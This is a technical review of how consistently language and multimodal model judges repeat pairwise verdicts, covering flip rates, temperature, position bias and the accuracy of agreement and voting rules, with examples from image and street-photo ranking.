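The ten models form nine neighboring pairs. In Gemini's rankings, six pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval when prompts and runs both varied. These numbers stayed the same when Ayyagari averaged the ten runs for each prompt, which largely removes the judge's inconsistency, and resampled only the prompts. When only the runs varied, three pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and two on AlpacaEval. Gemini's inconsistency was therefore enough to leave some pairs unresolved, but it did not increase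 the number already unresolved because of the limited sample of prompts. Across all the judges and both collections, 36 of 63 neighboring pairs were unresolved when prompts and runs both varied, and 35 when only the prompts varied.

A ranking of photographs uses one question throughout, so it has no sample of prompts. The nearest equivalent is the set of other photographs that each one happens to be compared with. A photograph compared mostly with safe-looking streets will win less often, however consistent the judge is. With 20 comparisons per photograph instead of 500, the standard deviations due to the judge's inconsistency and to the selection of comparison photographs would each be five times as large.

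Changing the judge affected the rankings more than rerunning it did. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau averaged 0.96 between two Gemini rankings but was 0.64 between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the two judges ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, based mostly on developers' product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight in every run of every judge that tested them. Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may be due to a length limit, which cut off about 13% of the answers and may have affected the judges differently.

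### Seventeen judges with fewer repeats

Norman and colleagues covered more models but repeated each query only three to five times. They measured consistency for 17 of their 21 judges, all at temperature zero, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness. The flip rate averaged 3.1% on MT-Bench, with individual judges ranging from 0.5% to 5.7%, and 5.0% on JudgeBench, with a range of 1.1% to 8.1%.

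With so few repeats, these flip rates are probably a little low, because the less likely verdict can win a majority by luck. A pair with a true flip rate of 30% will average only 21% over three runs. Counting disagreements between runs avoids this bias. When three verdicts split 2 to 1, the measured flip rate is one in three, but two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the disagreement rate is twice the flip rate. With five runs and two possible verdicts, it is 1.5 to 2 times the flip rate. Two runs therefore disagreed on about 5% to 6% of MT-Bench pairs and 8% to 10% of JudgeBench pairs.

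The researchers also reversed the order of the answers, and some of the judges that were most consistent when the order stayed the same changed many of their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the lowest flip rate on MT-Bench, at 0.5%, but reversing the order changed 19% of its verdicts. On JudgeBench, its flip rate was 1.3%, and reversal changed 37% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts when the order was reversed, about the same share as when it wasn't.

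*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. A judge compared 800 pairs 20 times each, and an estimated 97% or more of its verdicts would match the most common verdict for that pair. In a separate test of 1,120 pairs, reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs, depending on which of three small models was judging.

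### Temperature and repeatability

The highest rate of disagreement comes from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which ran three open models three times each on 761 MT-Bench pairs, with random sampling switched on. The most consistent model, Qwen 3 32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of pairs. For each remaining pair, at least two of the three possible comparisons between runs showed a disagreement, so two runs of this model disagreed on at least 26% of all pairs on average.

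The table puts the main results on one scale. Where a study reports only one of the two measures, the table gives a range or an estimate for the other.

| Judge and study | Temperature | Flip rate | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, *The Coin Flip Judge?* | 1 | 13.3% | at least 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same study | 1 | 13.9% | at least 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, same study | 0 | 2.8% | 3–6% |
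| GPT-4.1-mini, same study | 0 | 7.9% | 8–16% |
| Qwen 3 32B, Haldar and Hockenmaier | sampling on | at least 13% | at least 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, Ayyagari | 0 | about 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, same study | 0 | about 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval, same study | 0 | about 7% | 9.7% |
| Average of 17 judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues | 0 | 3.1% | 5–6% |
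| Average of 17 judges on JudgeBench, same study | 0 | 5.0% | 8–10% |

Flip rates are clearly lower at temperature 0, but the studies used different judges and pairs. Only Yagubyan measured pairwise flip rates for the same judges and pairs at two temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate by 79% for GPT-4o-mini and by 43% for GPT-4.1-mini. Norman and colleagues did not vary the temperature, but they cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

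At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven pairs, with an average flip rate of about 33%. Yagubyan suggests that these flips come from the provider's systems. The order in which each pair was shown could also explain them, if these trials randomized it as the main ones did. If order alone had decided the verdicts on those pairs, ten trials in random order would have produced an average flip rate of about 38%.

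Lowering the temperature does not necessarily make a judge more consistent when the order of the two texts is reversed. Feng and colleagues found that the rate of inconsistent verdicts barely changed with temperature. A lower temperature reduces conflicts that arise by chance, but it also makes a judge that slightly favours one position choose that position more often, and these effects may cancel out.

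Raising a judge's temperature affects its average scores less than its single verdicts. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the responses' intended levels stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. But the responses came from three widely spaced levels, so their order was easy to preserve.

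Switching sampling off makes verdicts most repeatable, but not most accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had their three models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source text, and checked the labels against human ones. Compared with an average sampled run, switching sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, while taking the majority of three sampled runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The drops were about the size of the ordinary variation between sampled runs or smaller, so they are weak evidence that sampling helps a single verdict.

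## How often multimodal judges repeat their verdicts

Papers on multimodal judges use "consistency" for at least three measurements. Some researchers repeat the same query and count how often the verdict changes. Others reverse the order of the two items and check whether the same item still wins, and others compare the verdicts of different judge models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats these as separate layers of a text judge's reliability and adds a fourth, sensitivity to temperature and the wording of the prompt.

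The measurements can give opposite results for the same judge. A judge that always chose the first photograph would score 100% on repeated queries and 0% on reversed ones. It would also agree perfectly with any other judge that did the same. None of the three measurements shows whether verdicts on different pairs fit a single ranking, because a judge can repeat every verdict and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

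A consistency figure means little without knowing how it was measured. In *MC-Search* (2026), a test of models that search for text and images, consistency is the correlation between the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen-VL-Plus, which was above 0.91 for every pair of judges. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), it is how often a judge picks the same one of two answers about an image when their order is swapped. Neither figure measures how often a judge would change its verdict on an identical query.

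### The Majority Consistency Criterion

In 2024, Chen and colleagues made an early measurement of how often multimodal judges repeat their verdicts, repeating each query six times with GPT-4V and Gemini. The judge saw an image, a question about it and two written answers, and either chose the better answer or declared a tie. The items compared were therefore texts, though the judge needed the image to assess them.

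The Majority Consistency Criterion counts a response as consistent if more than half of the repeats are identical, which means at least four out of six. GPT-4V met the criterion on 67.5% of pairs, compared with 61.1% when it scored single answers from 1 to 5 and 41.8% when it ranked a whole batch of answers. Gemini met it on 54.7% of pairs, 5.4% of single-answer scores and 33.8% of batch rankings.

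The criterion is easier to meet when there are fewer possible replies, which favors comparison, the task that looks most repeatable. A judge that picked at random would meet it 69% of the time with two possible verdicts, 30% with three, 8.5% with five scores, and about 0.1% with the 24 possible orders of four answers. GPT-4V's 41.8% on batches is therefore further from chance than its 67.5% on pairs.

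The criterion also gives only a rough idea of the flip rate. A pair passes if at least four of its six verdicts agree, so it can pass with two verdicts that differ from the most common one. In a pair that fails, at least half of the verdicts differ from the most common one. GPT-4V's 67.5% is therefore compatible with any flip rate from 16% to 44%. Chen and colleagues also report an average consistency of 0.836 for GPT-4V on pairs. If this is the average share of the most common verdict, GPT-4V's flip rate at temperature 0.9 was about 16%, slightly above the 13% to 14% for the two text judges in the previous section that ran at temperature 1.

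But some of the published numbers do not fit the stated definitions. Gemini's average of 0.781 on pairs is slightly higher than is possible given its 54.7%, and its 5.4% on scores is lower than random scoring should produce. The researchers may have calculated one of the measures differently from how they describe it, so the flip rates are approximate.

### Four repeats across images, video and audio

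*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to tasks with video and sound. Its collection covers 15 combinations of input and output, such as answering a question about a video or generating audio from an image. The researchers repeated each prompt four times at a temperature of 0.7 and again allowed ties. Gemini 1.5 Pro met the majority criterion on about 90% of pairs and 76% of single scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent on pairs but more consistent on single scores, at over 80%.

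With four repeats, a majority means at least three identical verdicts, which is somewhat harder for a fairly steady judge to reach than four out of six. A judge that chooses the same item 80% of the time reaches a majority about 85% of the time with four repeats and about 92% of the time with six. An easier test therefore doesn't explain the high figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the pairs and temperatures also differed from those in the 2024 study. Even with that high figure, the flip rate could be anywhere from 5% to 27.5%.

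Consistency also depended on the question. When Pu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash which response was better in clarity, coherence or completeness, its verdicts met the consistency criterion on fewer than 60% of pairs. They suggest that asking about extra qualities may add uncertainty to the decision. Some of these qualities also make little sense for some media (the coherence of a sound effect, for example), so a judge may have had little basis for choosing.

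The headline figures combine all the media, so they do not show whether judges repeat their verdicts less often on video and audio than on images. The judges matched human choices less often on video and audio, but that measures the validity of their verdicts rather than how often they repeat them.

### Repeated image pairs on models from 2026

A limited search of preprints found one study that repeats identical image-pair queries on 2026 models and reports how often the verdict changes. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) took ten photographs with a wide range of brightness and processed each with seven methods for showing such photographs on an ordinary screen. The seven versions of each photograph make 21 pairs, or 210 pairs across all ten. Six judges saw each pair three times at temperature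 1 and had to say which image had higher contrast, which was more colorful and which was better overall. They could not answer "tie".

The study reports a "variability rate" for each judge and question. The published values match the share of pairs on which two runs disagreed, averaged over the three combinations of two runs. With three runs and two possible verdicts, the flip rate is half the variability rate.

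| Judge | Two runs disagree: contrast | Two runs disagree: colorfulness | Two runs disagree: overall quality | Flip rate: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4% | 8.9% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| InternVL-3.5 38B | 17.8% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 6.5% |

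On overall quality, the average image judge gave different verdicts in two runs on about 8% of pairs, compared with at least 18% for the small OpenAI text judges at the same temperature. The image judges were mostly larger and newer, and some of their pairs may have been easy, so the comparison does not show that images are easier to judge consistently than text. Mehmood and colleagues say verdicts tended to change when the two images differed only slightly.

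The published average (10.5%), maximum and standard deviation for Gemini imply that two of its three runs disagreed with each other on about 5% of pairs, while the third disagreed with each of them on 13% to 14%. Independent chance variation should affect all three runs about equally, so something may have changed between runs, perhaps on the provider's side. The study does not investigate this. If something did change, repeats sent minutes apart could make a judge look more consistent than repeats sent on different days.

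The number of queries is too small to include reversed pairs, so each pair seems to have appeared in only one order. Claude's near-perfect consistency therefore doesn't show that it would give the same verdicts if the order were reversed.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect than repeating the query. The share of pairs on which two models chose different images ranged from 10% (GPT-5.2 and Gemini, on contrast) to 65% (Grok and InternVL, on overall quality). Two judges choosing at random would disagree only half the time, so Grok and InternVL must have had opposite preferences on many pairs. Some of those could be preferences for opposite image positions, which would not be detectable if the images were always shown in the same order.

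The most consistent judge also did not always agree best with people. On overall quality, GPT-5.2's ranking of the seven processing methods correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from 20 human observers. The other five judges, including Claude, had correlations of about 0.54 to 0.64. These figures are very uncertain because only seven methods were ranked.

GenArena's small judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, was about as consistent as InternVL. Its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 implies that two runs disagreed on about 15% of pairs, if there were no ties and the two verdicts were equally common.

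### Repeated judgements of single images

Studies that repeat judgements of one image at a time include more street scenes. They show how much the rest of the query can affect a judgement, though they do not test pairwise verdicts.

In *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*, Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 143 street-view images of houses. Each model labelled every image five times, choosing one label for each of 12 attributes, including safety, walkability and the condition of the house. Two runs gave different labels 5.9% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.9% for GPT-5.4. Claude was again the most consistent, but Gemini's labels were closest to those of human experts on a subset of 25 images.

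Yao and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes in every run, so the changes between runs reflect both chance and that order. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) measures the two effects separately, using the scores that models gave to street photographs. At temperature zero, repeating the same query changed a photograph's score by an average of 0.011 points, or about 1% of the typical difference between two places in the same city. Rearranging the 12 questions in the query changed it by 0.53 points, or 45% of that difference. The housing labels came from different models, but the order of the attributes could easily account for much of their variation too.

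To save money, a designer might ask about safety, greenery and cleanliness in one query. Asking the questions in a fixed order will make the verdicts look more repeatable, but each verdict may depend partly on that order. A query that asks only about safety avoids this problem.

In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, scores for the same spot differed more from one camera visit to the next than between question orders. A model that ranks the same photographs very consistently may therefore rank the streets much less consistently when they are photographed again.

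Other studies report only how much an average changes. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the safety and helpfulness of replies in conversations about images. It scored the same replies three times on a scale of 1 to 5. Across the three runs, the average scores for each tested model had standard deviations of about 0.003 to 0.066. Individual scores can change much more than their average. If each of 900 scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 / √900, or 0.02.

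*InfoEdit* (2026), a test of edited infographics, has the same limitation. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 800 outputs from each of two image editors five times. Its agreement with the majority of human judges was 92.4% for one editor and 93.6% for the other, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points. These look tiny. But if the judge gave one right-or-wrong verdict per output and the changes were independent, a standard deviation of 0.7 points would mean that two runs differed on about

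2 × 800 × 0.007² ≈ 0.08,

or 8% of outputs. Five runs are too few to estimate this precisely, but the small standard deviations are clearly compatible with a fair number of changed verdicts.

### Tests that reverse the order

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *2AFC Prompting of Large Multimodal Models for Image Quality Assessment*, used two-alternative forced choice, a standard method in perception research in which an observer must pick one of two options. They showed the models each pair of images once in each order, asked which image had better visual quality, and defined consistency as the share of pairs for which the same image won both times.

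GPT-4V was consistent on 82% of randomly chosen pairs, while four small open models were consistent on 19% to 43%. A judge that chose at random without regard to position would have been consistent on 50%, so the small models' results suggest a strong order effect. The least consistent model, XComposer-VL, chose the first image about 80% of the time.

Consistency fell sharply on closer pairs. GPT-4V scored 65% on photographs of similar quality, 42% on copies of an image with the same kind of distortion at different strengths, and 33% on copies with different kinds of distortion at the same strength. One person who took the same tests scored 86%, 91% and 77%. With the mildest distortions, GPT-4V gave consistent answers on 1% of pairs and the person on 41%. A collection with many similar photographs will therefore produce far more conflicts than a varied one.

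Zhu and colleagues sent only one query per order, so their figures combine chance with order effects. GPT-4V was inconsistent on 18% of random pairs. This might be mostly chance, since it changed its verdicts at a similar rate when Chen and colleagues repeated identical queries. But chance can't be the main explanation for close pairs with consistency below 50%.

In *PairBench*, Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) also reversed pairs, but they asked models to rate the similarity of the two items from 1 to 10. Many pairs consisted of an image and an altered copy, such as a blurred, rotated or recolored one. Similarity should be the same in either order, so they checked whether the two scores were within one point of each other. Most models had trouble with this. A score outside the scale or in the wrong format also counted as a failure, so the measure includes some errors unrelated to order.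 Feizi and colleagues did not test repeated queries or ask models to pick a winner.

### What remains unmeasured

Even recent studies of pairwise judging often don't repeat comparisons with the items in the same order. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B choose between a good image and a copy with a deliberate error. They ran each comparison once in each order, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Depending on the model and the prompt, the judges failed to prefer the good image on 18% to 36% of pairs. It is impossible to tell from these results how much of that failure rate was due to chance, because no query was repeated exactly.

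The search found no repeat rates for image pairs on models newer than those Mehmood and colleagues tested, and none for pairs of street photographs. For video and audio pairs, it found nothing more recent than *Judge Anything*. It also found no study that repeated the same image pairs several times in each order.

A designer can run such a test on a particular judge and collection by having the model judge each of 200 pairs twice in the same order, which takes 400 queries. If the true disagreement rate between runs is 8%, the measured rate will usually fall between 4% and 12%. Another 400 queries with the photographs swapped would show how much more often the verdicts change when the order changes.

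## Agreement rules for repeated queries

Agreement rules are easiest to analyze for a judge that chooses the right item (the one people would choose) with probability p and the wrong one with probability q = 1 − p. Here q is a probability, not the number of queries per pair. The calculations assume for now that p is the same for every pair, that ties are not allowed and that repeated verdicts are independent. The program shows the two items in random order each time, so any order effect is treated as random variation.

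### Two-of-two, two-of-three and three-of-three

Under two-of-two, the program asks twice and accepts a result only if the verdicts match. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability q², so the rule accepts a share p² + q² of pairs. Among those pairs, the share of right results is

p² / (p² + q²).

At p = 0.8, both verdicts are right on 64% of pairs, both are wrong on 4% and they conflict on 32%. The program gets a result for 68% of pairs, and 94.1% of those results are right.

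Under two-of-three, the program accepts the verdict that at least two of three queries give. That verdict is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²q. The sum simplifies to

p²(3 − 2p),

which is 89.6% at p = 0.8. When the first two verdicts match, a third cannot change the outcome, so the program only needs to ask again after a conflict. Conflicts have a probability of 2pq, which makes the average cost 2 + 2pq queries per pair, or 2.32 at p = 0.8. The average never exceeds 2.5.

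Two-of-three keeps every result that two-of-two accepts and adds a third verdict on each pair where the first two conflict. The first two verdicts are both right on 64% of pairs and conflict on 32%. The third verdict is right 80% of the time, like any single query, so two-of-three is right on 64% + 0.8 × 32% = 89.6% of pairs. Two-of-two gives more accurate results but leaves about a third of the pairs without one, so a designer who needs a result for every pair has to accept the less accurate results on those pairs too.

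The three-of-three rule accepts a verdict only when all three queries agree. Each additional matching verdict multiplies the odds of being right by p/q. At p = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 for a single query, 16 to 1 for two matching verdicts and 64 to 1 for three.

| Rule and measure | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query: right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Two-of-two: pairs accepted | 52% | 68% | 90.5% |
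| Two-of-two: accepted results that are right | 69.2% | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Two-of-three: right | 64.8% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Two-of-three: average queries, stopping early | 2.48 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Three-of-three: pairs accepted | 28% | 52% | 85.8% |
| Three-of-three: accepted results that are right | 77.1% | 98.5% | 99.99% |

The rules help least when the judge is least accurate. At p = 0.6, three-of-three discards 72% of pairs and is still wrong on almost a quarter of the rest. If p is below 0.5, repetition makes the results worse. For example, two-of-three lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%.

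A second query alone also doesn't improve accuracy if the program has to pick a winner every time. Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two votes, with a coin toss when they conflict, are exactly as accurate as one. The benefit comes from rejecting conflicting votes or asking again.

The early-stopping version of two-of-three also works with a panel of different models. In *HistGramBench* (2026), a test in which models redraw historical mathematical diagrams, three judge models do some of the checking by deciding whether statements about a drawing are true. If the first two agree, their answer stands, and otherwise the third decides. A judge may not assess drawings by a model from its own family, so three of the tested models had only two eligible judges. Those two disagreed on 18% to 27% of the statements, and the researchers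 let one of them decide alone instead of rejecting the disagreements. The formulas above don't apply directly to such a panel, because each model has its own p and its own persistent errors.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable replies

When only two verdicts are possible, any three verdicts include at least two that match, so a two-of-three rule never rejects a comparison. A two-of-two rule rejects comparisons where the verdicts differ, so switching from it to two-of-three removes the filter instead of making it stricter.

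The two-of-three rule can reject a pair only if the judge can give a third verdict, such as "tie". Suppose the judge answers A 60% of the time, B 20% and "tie" 20%. Three queries then give three different verdicts 14% of the time (6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2). This probability is highest, at 22%, when all three verdicts are equally likely.

Refusals and unreadable replies have a larger effect, because two of them do not produce a verdict. If 10% of replies are unreadable and the judge is right in 80% of the others, two-of-two rejects 45% of pairs, compared with 32% when every reply is readable. Two-of-three rejects about 11%.

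Perez and Fusco (2026), in *UVLM*, describe a rule of this kind in free software that puts the same questions about images to different open models. The user can set the program to run each question two to five times. The program ignores unreadable replies when it finds the most common answer, but counts them when it checks whether more than half of all runs agree. With the default of two runs, both answers must match, and with three runs, two must match. Four runs require three matching answers, so adding a fourth run makes the rule stricter. At p = 0.8, with two possible answers, about 15% of questions would end without agreement after four runs, compared with none after three. The program records the most common answer even when the runs disagree, and notes separately whether they agreed, so a user who overlooks the note will also accept answers that failed the agreement rule.

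Perez and Fusco tested the software on 120 photographs of French streets, asking questions about single images, such as how many vehicles there were or whether there was a sidewalk. They ran each question three times, but with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so the three runs probably gave the same answer nearly every time. They did not report results without voting, so the test does not show whether voting helped. Unreadable replies were rare for most models, though one model gave them in 10.9% of runs when it had to reason before answering. Repeating a query at temperature zero may well produce the same unreadable reply.

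The largest model Perez and Fusco tested took about 160 seconds per image to reason through five questions three times each, and they stopped after 25 images. Skipping the third run whenever the first two matched would have saved up to a third of that time. A later workflow for rating suburban streets, *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators* (2026), uses the same software and includes its voting feature.

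Other designers do not repeat queries. In *Pairwise Comparison-Based Salient Object Ranking Using Multimodal Large Models*, Liu, Song and Chen (2026) asked GPT-5.2 which of two objects in a photograph was more eye-catching, with "Equal" allowed as an answer. They asked once per pair, reasoning that a temperature of zero guarantees the same reply. The measurements in earlier sections show that this is often nearly true but not guaranteed.

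### Pairs of mixed difficulty

Real collections contain both easy and hard pairs, which reduces the benefit of voting. Suppose the judge is right 98% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half, so a single query is right 79% of the time on average. If accuracy were 79% on every pair, a two-of-three vote would raise it to 89%. With the mixed pairs, the vote raises accuracy from 98% to 99.9% on the easy ones and from 60% to 64.8% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is then about 82%, a gain of three points instead of ten.

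The two-of-two rule is also less accurate on the mixed pairs than it would be if every pair had the average p of 0.79. It accepts 74% of the mixed pairs and is right on 89% of those, instead of 93%. Using five votes instead of three would raise the accuracy of majority voting only to 84%, because accuracy on the hard pairs improves so slowly with more votes.

Researchers' measurements are closer to the mixture than to a single value of p. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, a few pairs produced most of the flips.

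A designer can estimate the gain in advance from a sample of pairs for which the human choice is known. In Liu's analysis, the accuracy of two-of-three is

3E[p²] − 2E[p³],

where E is the average over pairs. Two queries per pair are enough to estimate the first of these averages, because E[p²] is the share of pairs on which both verdicts are right. They do not determine E[p³], but they limit it to a range. In the mixed example, both verdicts are right on 66% of pairs, one is right on 26% and neither is on 8%. Liu's formulas then put the accuracy of two-of-three between 82.1% and 87.7%, and the true figure of 82.3% is near the bottom of that range.

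Voting is certain to help, whatever the mix of difficulties, if pairs with one right verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The shares here, 26% and 8%, meet this condition. In a small sample the shares are uncertain, so meeting it narrowly proves little. When Liu applied the method to two collections of yes-or-no questions about text, voting helped some models much more than others, and in one case a model that was less accurate than another on single queries became more accurate after voting.

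Measured gains from voting are mostly small. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) tested multimodal judges on pairs of answers about images. Seven votes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.3% to 62.7%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Five votes lowered the accuracy of two large open models, Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 percentage points and Molmo-72B by 2.6. Voting is expected to lower accuracy if a judge has a less than 50% chance of choosing correctly on enough of the pairs. These are old models, but *MR. Judge* (2025) reports a clear improvement from voting on the same test with a judge trained to reason, run at a temperature of 0.9 to make its verdicts more varied.

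For text, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) varied the number of votes with six judges that checked whether a piece of work met a stated requirement. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. The gain was modest for research reports and larger for the records of coding agents, where single verdicts were less stable.

### A comparison of rules on images

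A search found no study that ran two-of-two and two-of-three on the same image pairs. The closest is Seo's *When the Judge Acts* (2026), in which a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose the best of three or four generated pictures for each of 300 prompts about culturally specific scenes, such as a Chilean family lunch. The model made each choice three times at temperature zero, with the pictures in a different order each time. People had already rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Seo compared the chosen picture's rating with the average for that prompt, which is the expected rating of a random choice.

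| Rule | Prompts with a result | Gain over random choice | Chose a top-rated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 100% | 0.039 | 51.0% |
| Most common of three choices, always picking a winner | 100% | 0.065 | 54.3% |
| Two-of-three | 80.7% | 0.094 | 61.2% |
| Three-of-three | 40.3% | 0.141 | 71.1% |

The two-of-three rule could reject prompts here because there were more than two pictures to choose from. Stricter rules gave better choices on fewer prompts, which looks like the trade-off in the arithmetic. The prompts that passed three-of-three were not obviously easier, since the ratings of their pictures differed slightly more than on the rejected prompts, leaving more room for a bad choice.

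When the three choices were all different, the rule that always picked a winner chose by the order of the pictures' file names. The published averages imply that pictures chosen this way were rated about 0.06 below a random choice. Using two-of-three agreement and picking at random for the remaining prompts would have given an overall gain of about 0.076, better than the 0.065 in the table.

With a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the three-of-three rule raised the gain only from 0.097 for single choices to 0.118, while rejecting 43% of prompts. On the rejected prompts, the 8B model's original choice still beat a random one by 0.068, whereas the 4B model's was worse than random by 0.030. The 4B model chose the first picture in 49% of queries, where 28% would be expected by chance, and requiring the same choice across different orders filters out choices that depend on position. The 8B model had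 almost no such preference, so the rule mostly discarded good choices. A designer who changes the judge should therefore test the agreement rule again, including on the pairs it rejects.

### What to do with rejected pairs

A program can ask again about a rejected pair, record a tie or drop it.

If the program starts again with two new queries whenever two verdicts conflict, it can give every pair a result without lowering accuracy. At p = 0.8, the results are right 94.1% of the time, as in two-of-two, and each pair takes an average of 2 / (p² + q²), or 2.94, queries. This is equivalent to continuing until one item leads by two verdicts. *BARS* (2026), a study of when to stop sampling a language model, describes a slightly different rule that stops when the last few verdicts are identical. If two identical verdicts are required, the process stops after A, B, B but not after A, B, A, although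 A has two of the three. The table compares these rules at p = 0.8.

| Rule | Right | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Two-of-three, stopping early | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| Continue until two verdicts in a row match | 91.4% | 2.57 |
| Continue until one item leads by two | 94.1% | 2.94 |
| Three-of-five, stopping early | 94.2% | 3.63 |

Querying until one item leads by two clearly uses queries more efficiently here than three-of-five. But it has no fixed limit, and when the judge is equally likely to pick either item, it takes four queries on average to declare a winner that is due to chance. With a cap of six queries, one in eight such pairs would end in a tie because neither item had reached a lead of two.

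Some stopping rules require much more evidence. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tests one that starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the chance that the judge picks A. After each query, the rule calculates the probability that the leading verdict is the one the judge would give most often, and it stops querying when that probability reaches 95%. Two matching verdicts give 87.5%, three give 93.8% and four give 96.9%, so the rule never stops before the fourth query. A two-to-one vote gives only 69%, which makes it weak evidence about a single pair.

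Stopping early saves queries but not necessarily time. In the same study's test on multiple-choice questions, two small models generated 26% and 36% less text with an early-stopping rule than with a fixed 16 votes taken one at a time, but sending all 16 queries at once still finished sooner. The delay is small for two-of-three, since the program can send two queries for every pair together, then a third for all the pairs with conflicting answers together. Binary insertion is an exception because each result determines the next pair.

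Recording a tie requires no extra queries and, as shown earlier, gives the same win totals as counting each verdict as half a win. If the ranking method accepts several results per pair, the program can enter every verdict without an agreement rule.

Dropping the pair is riskier, because most of the dropped pairs are hard. In the mixed example, the two-of-two rule rejects 26% of pairs, and 92% of those come from the hard half. As a result, hard pairs make up 50% of the comparisons but 35% of the accepted results.

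The effect of the two-of-two rule on a ranking depends on how the program calculates the ranking. A Bradley–Terry model overestimates the gaps between items' scores by a factor of two. Each gap is the logarithm of the odds that one item beats the other, and the rule squares those odds. With enough data, the order of the items should stay the same.

Ranking by the share of comparisons won is more vulnerable to dropped conflicts. Suppose photographs A and B look equally safe, and the judge prefers each of them to ten close rivals 60% of the time. By chance, the program also compares A with ten clearly unsafe streets, which A beats 98% of the time, and B with ten clearly safe streets, which B beats 2% of the time. Their expected win rates are 79% for A and 31% for B. If the program drops pairs with conflicting answers under the two-of-two rule, the rates become 89% and 24%. The gap, which should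 be zero, grows from 48 to 65 percentage points.

Dropping pairs can remove far more comparisons for some items than for others. In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare all 184,528 pairs of 608 satellite images from Tanzania and say which place looked wealthier. If the reply named both images or neither, or the query failed, the program tried once more before dropping the pair. It dropped 26,757 pairs, or 14.5%. Each image took part in 607 comparisons. The median image lost 77 of them, but one lost only 3 and another lost 333, more than half.

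The researchers ran the pairs in random order and the failure rate stayed steady, so they concluded that particular images caused the failures, not a temporary problem at the provider. Images of wealthier places had slightly more comparisons dropped (correlation 0.13). These pairs were dropped because of ambiguous replies or failed queries, not conflicting verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether the images in them were closely matched. But any program that drops pairs can count the dropped comparisons for each item in the same way, and run extra comparisons for the items with the most.

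### Estimating the error rate from conflicts

Agreement between repeated verdicts can also give an estimate of how often the judge is wrong, without any human labels. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, starts from a judge with the same error rate ε on every pair, so that ε is the q used above. Two queries, one in each order, conflict with a probability of 2ε(1 − ε), and both are wrong with a probability of ε². If a share D of pairs conflict, solving for the error rate gives

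ε = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

A conflict rate of 32% gives an error rate of 20%, which matches the example at p = 0.8. (There is a second solution, 80%, which the formula rules out by assuming that the judge is right more often than not.)

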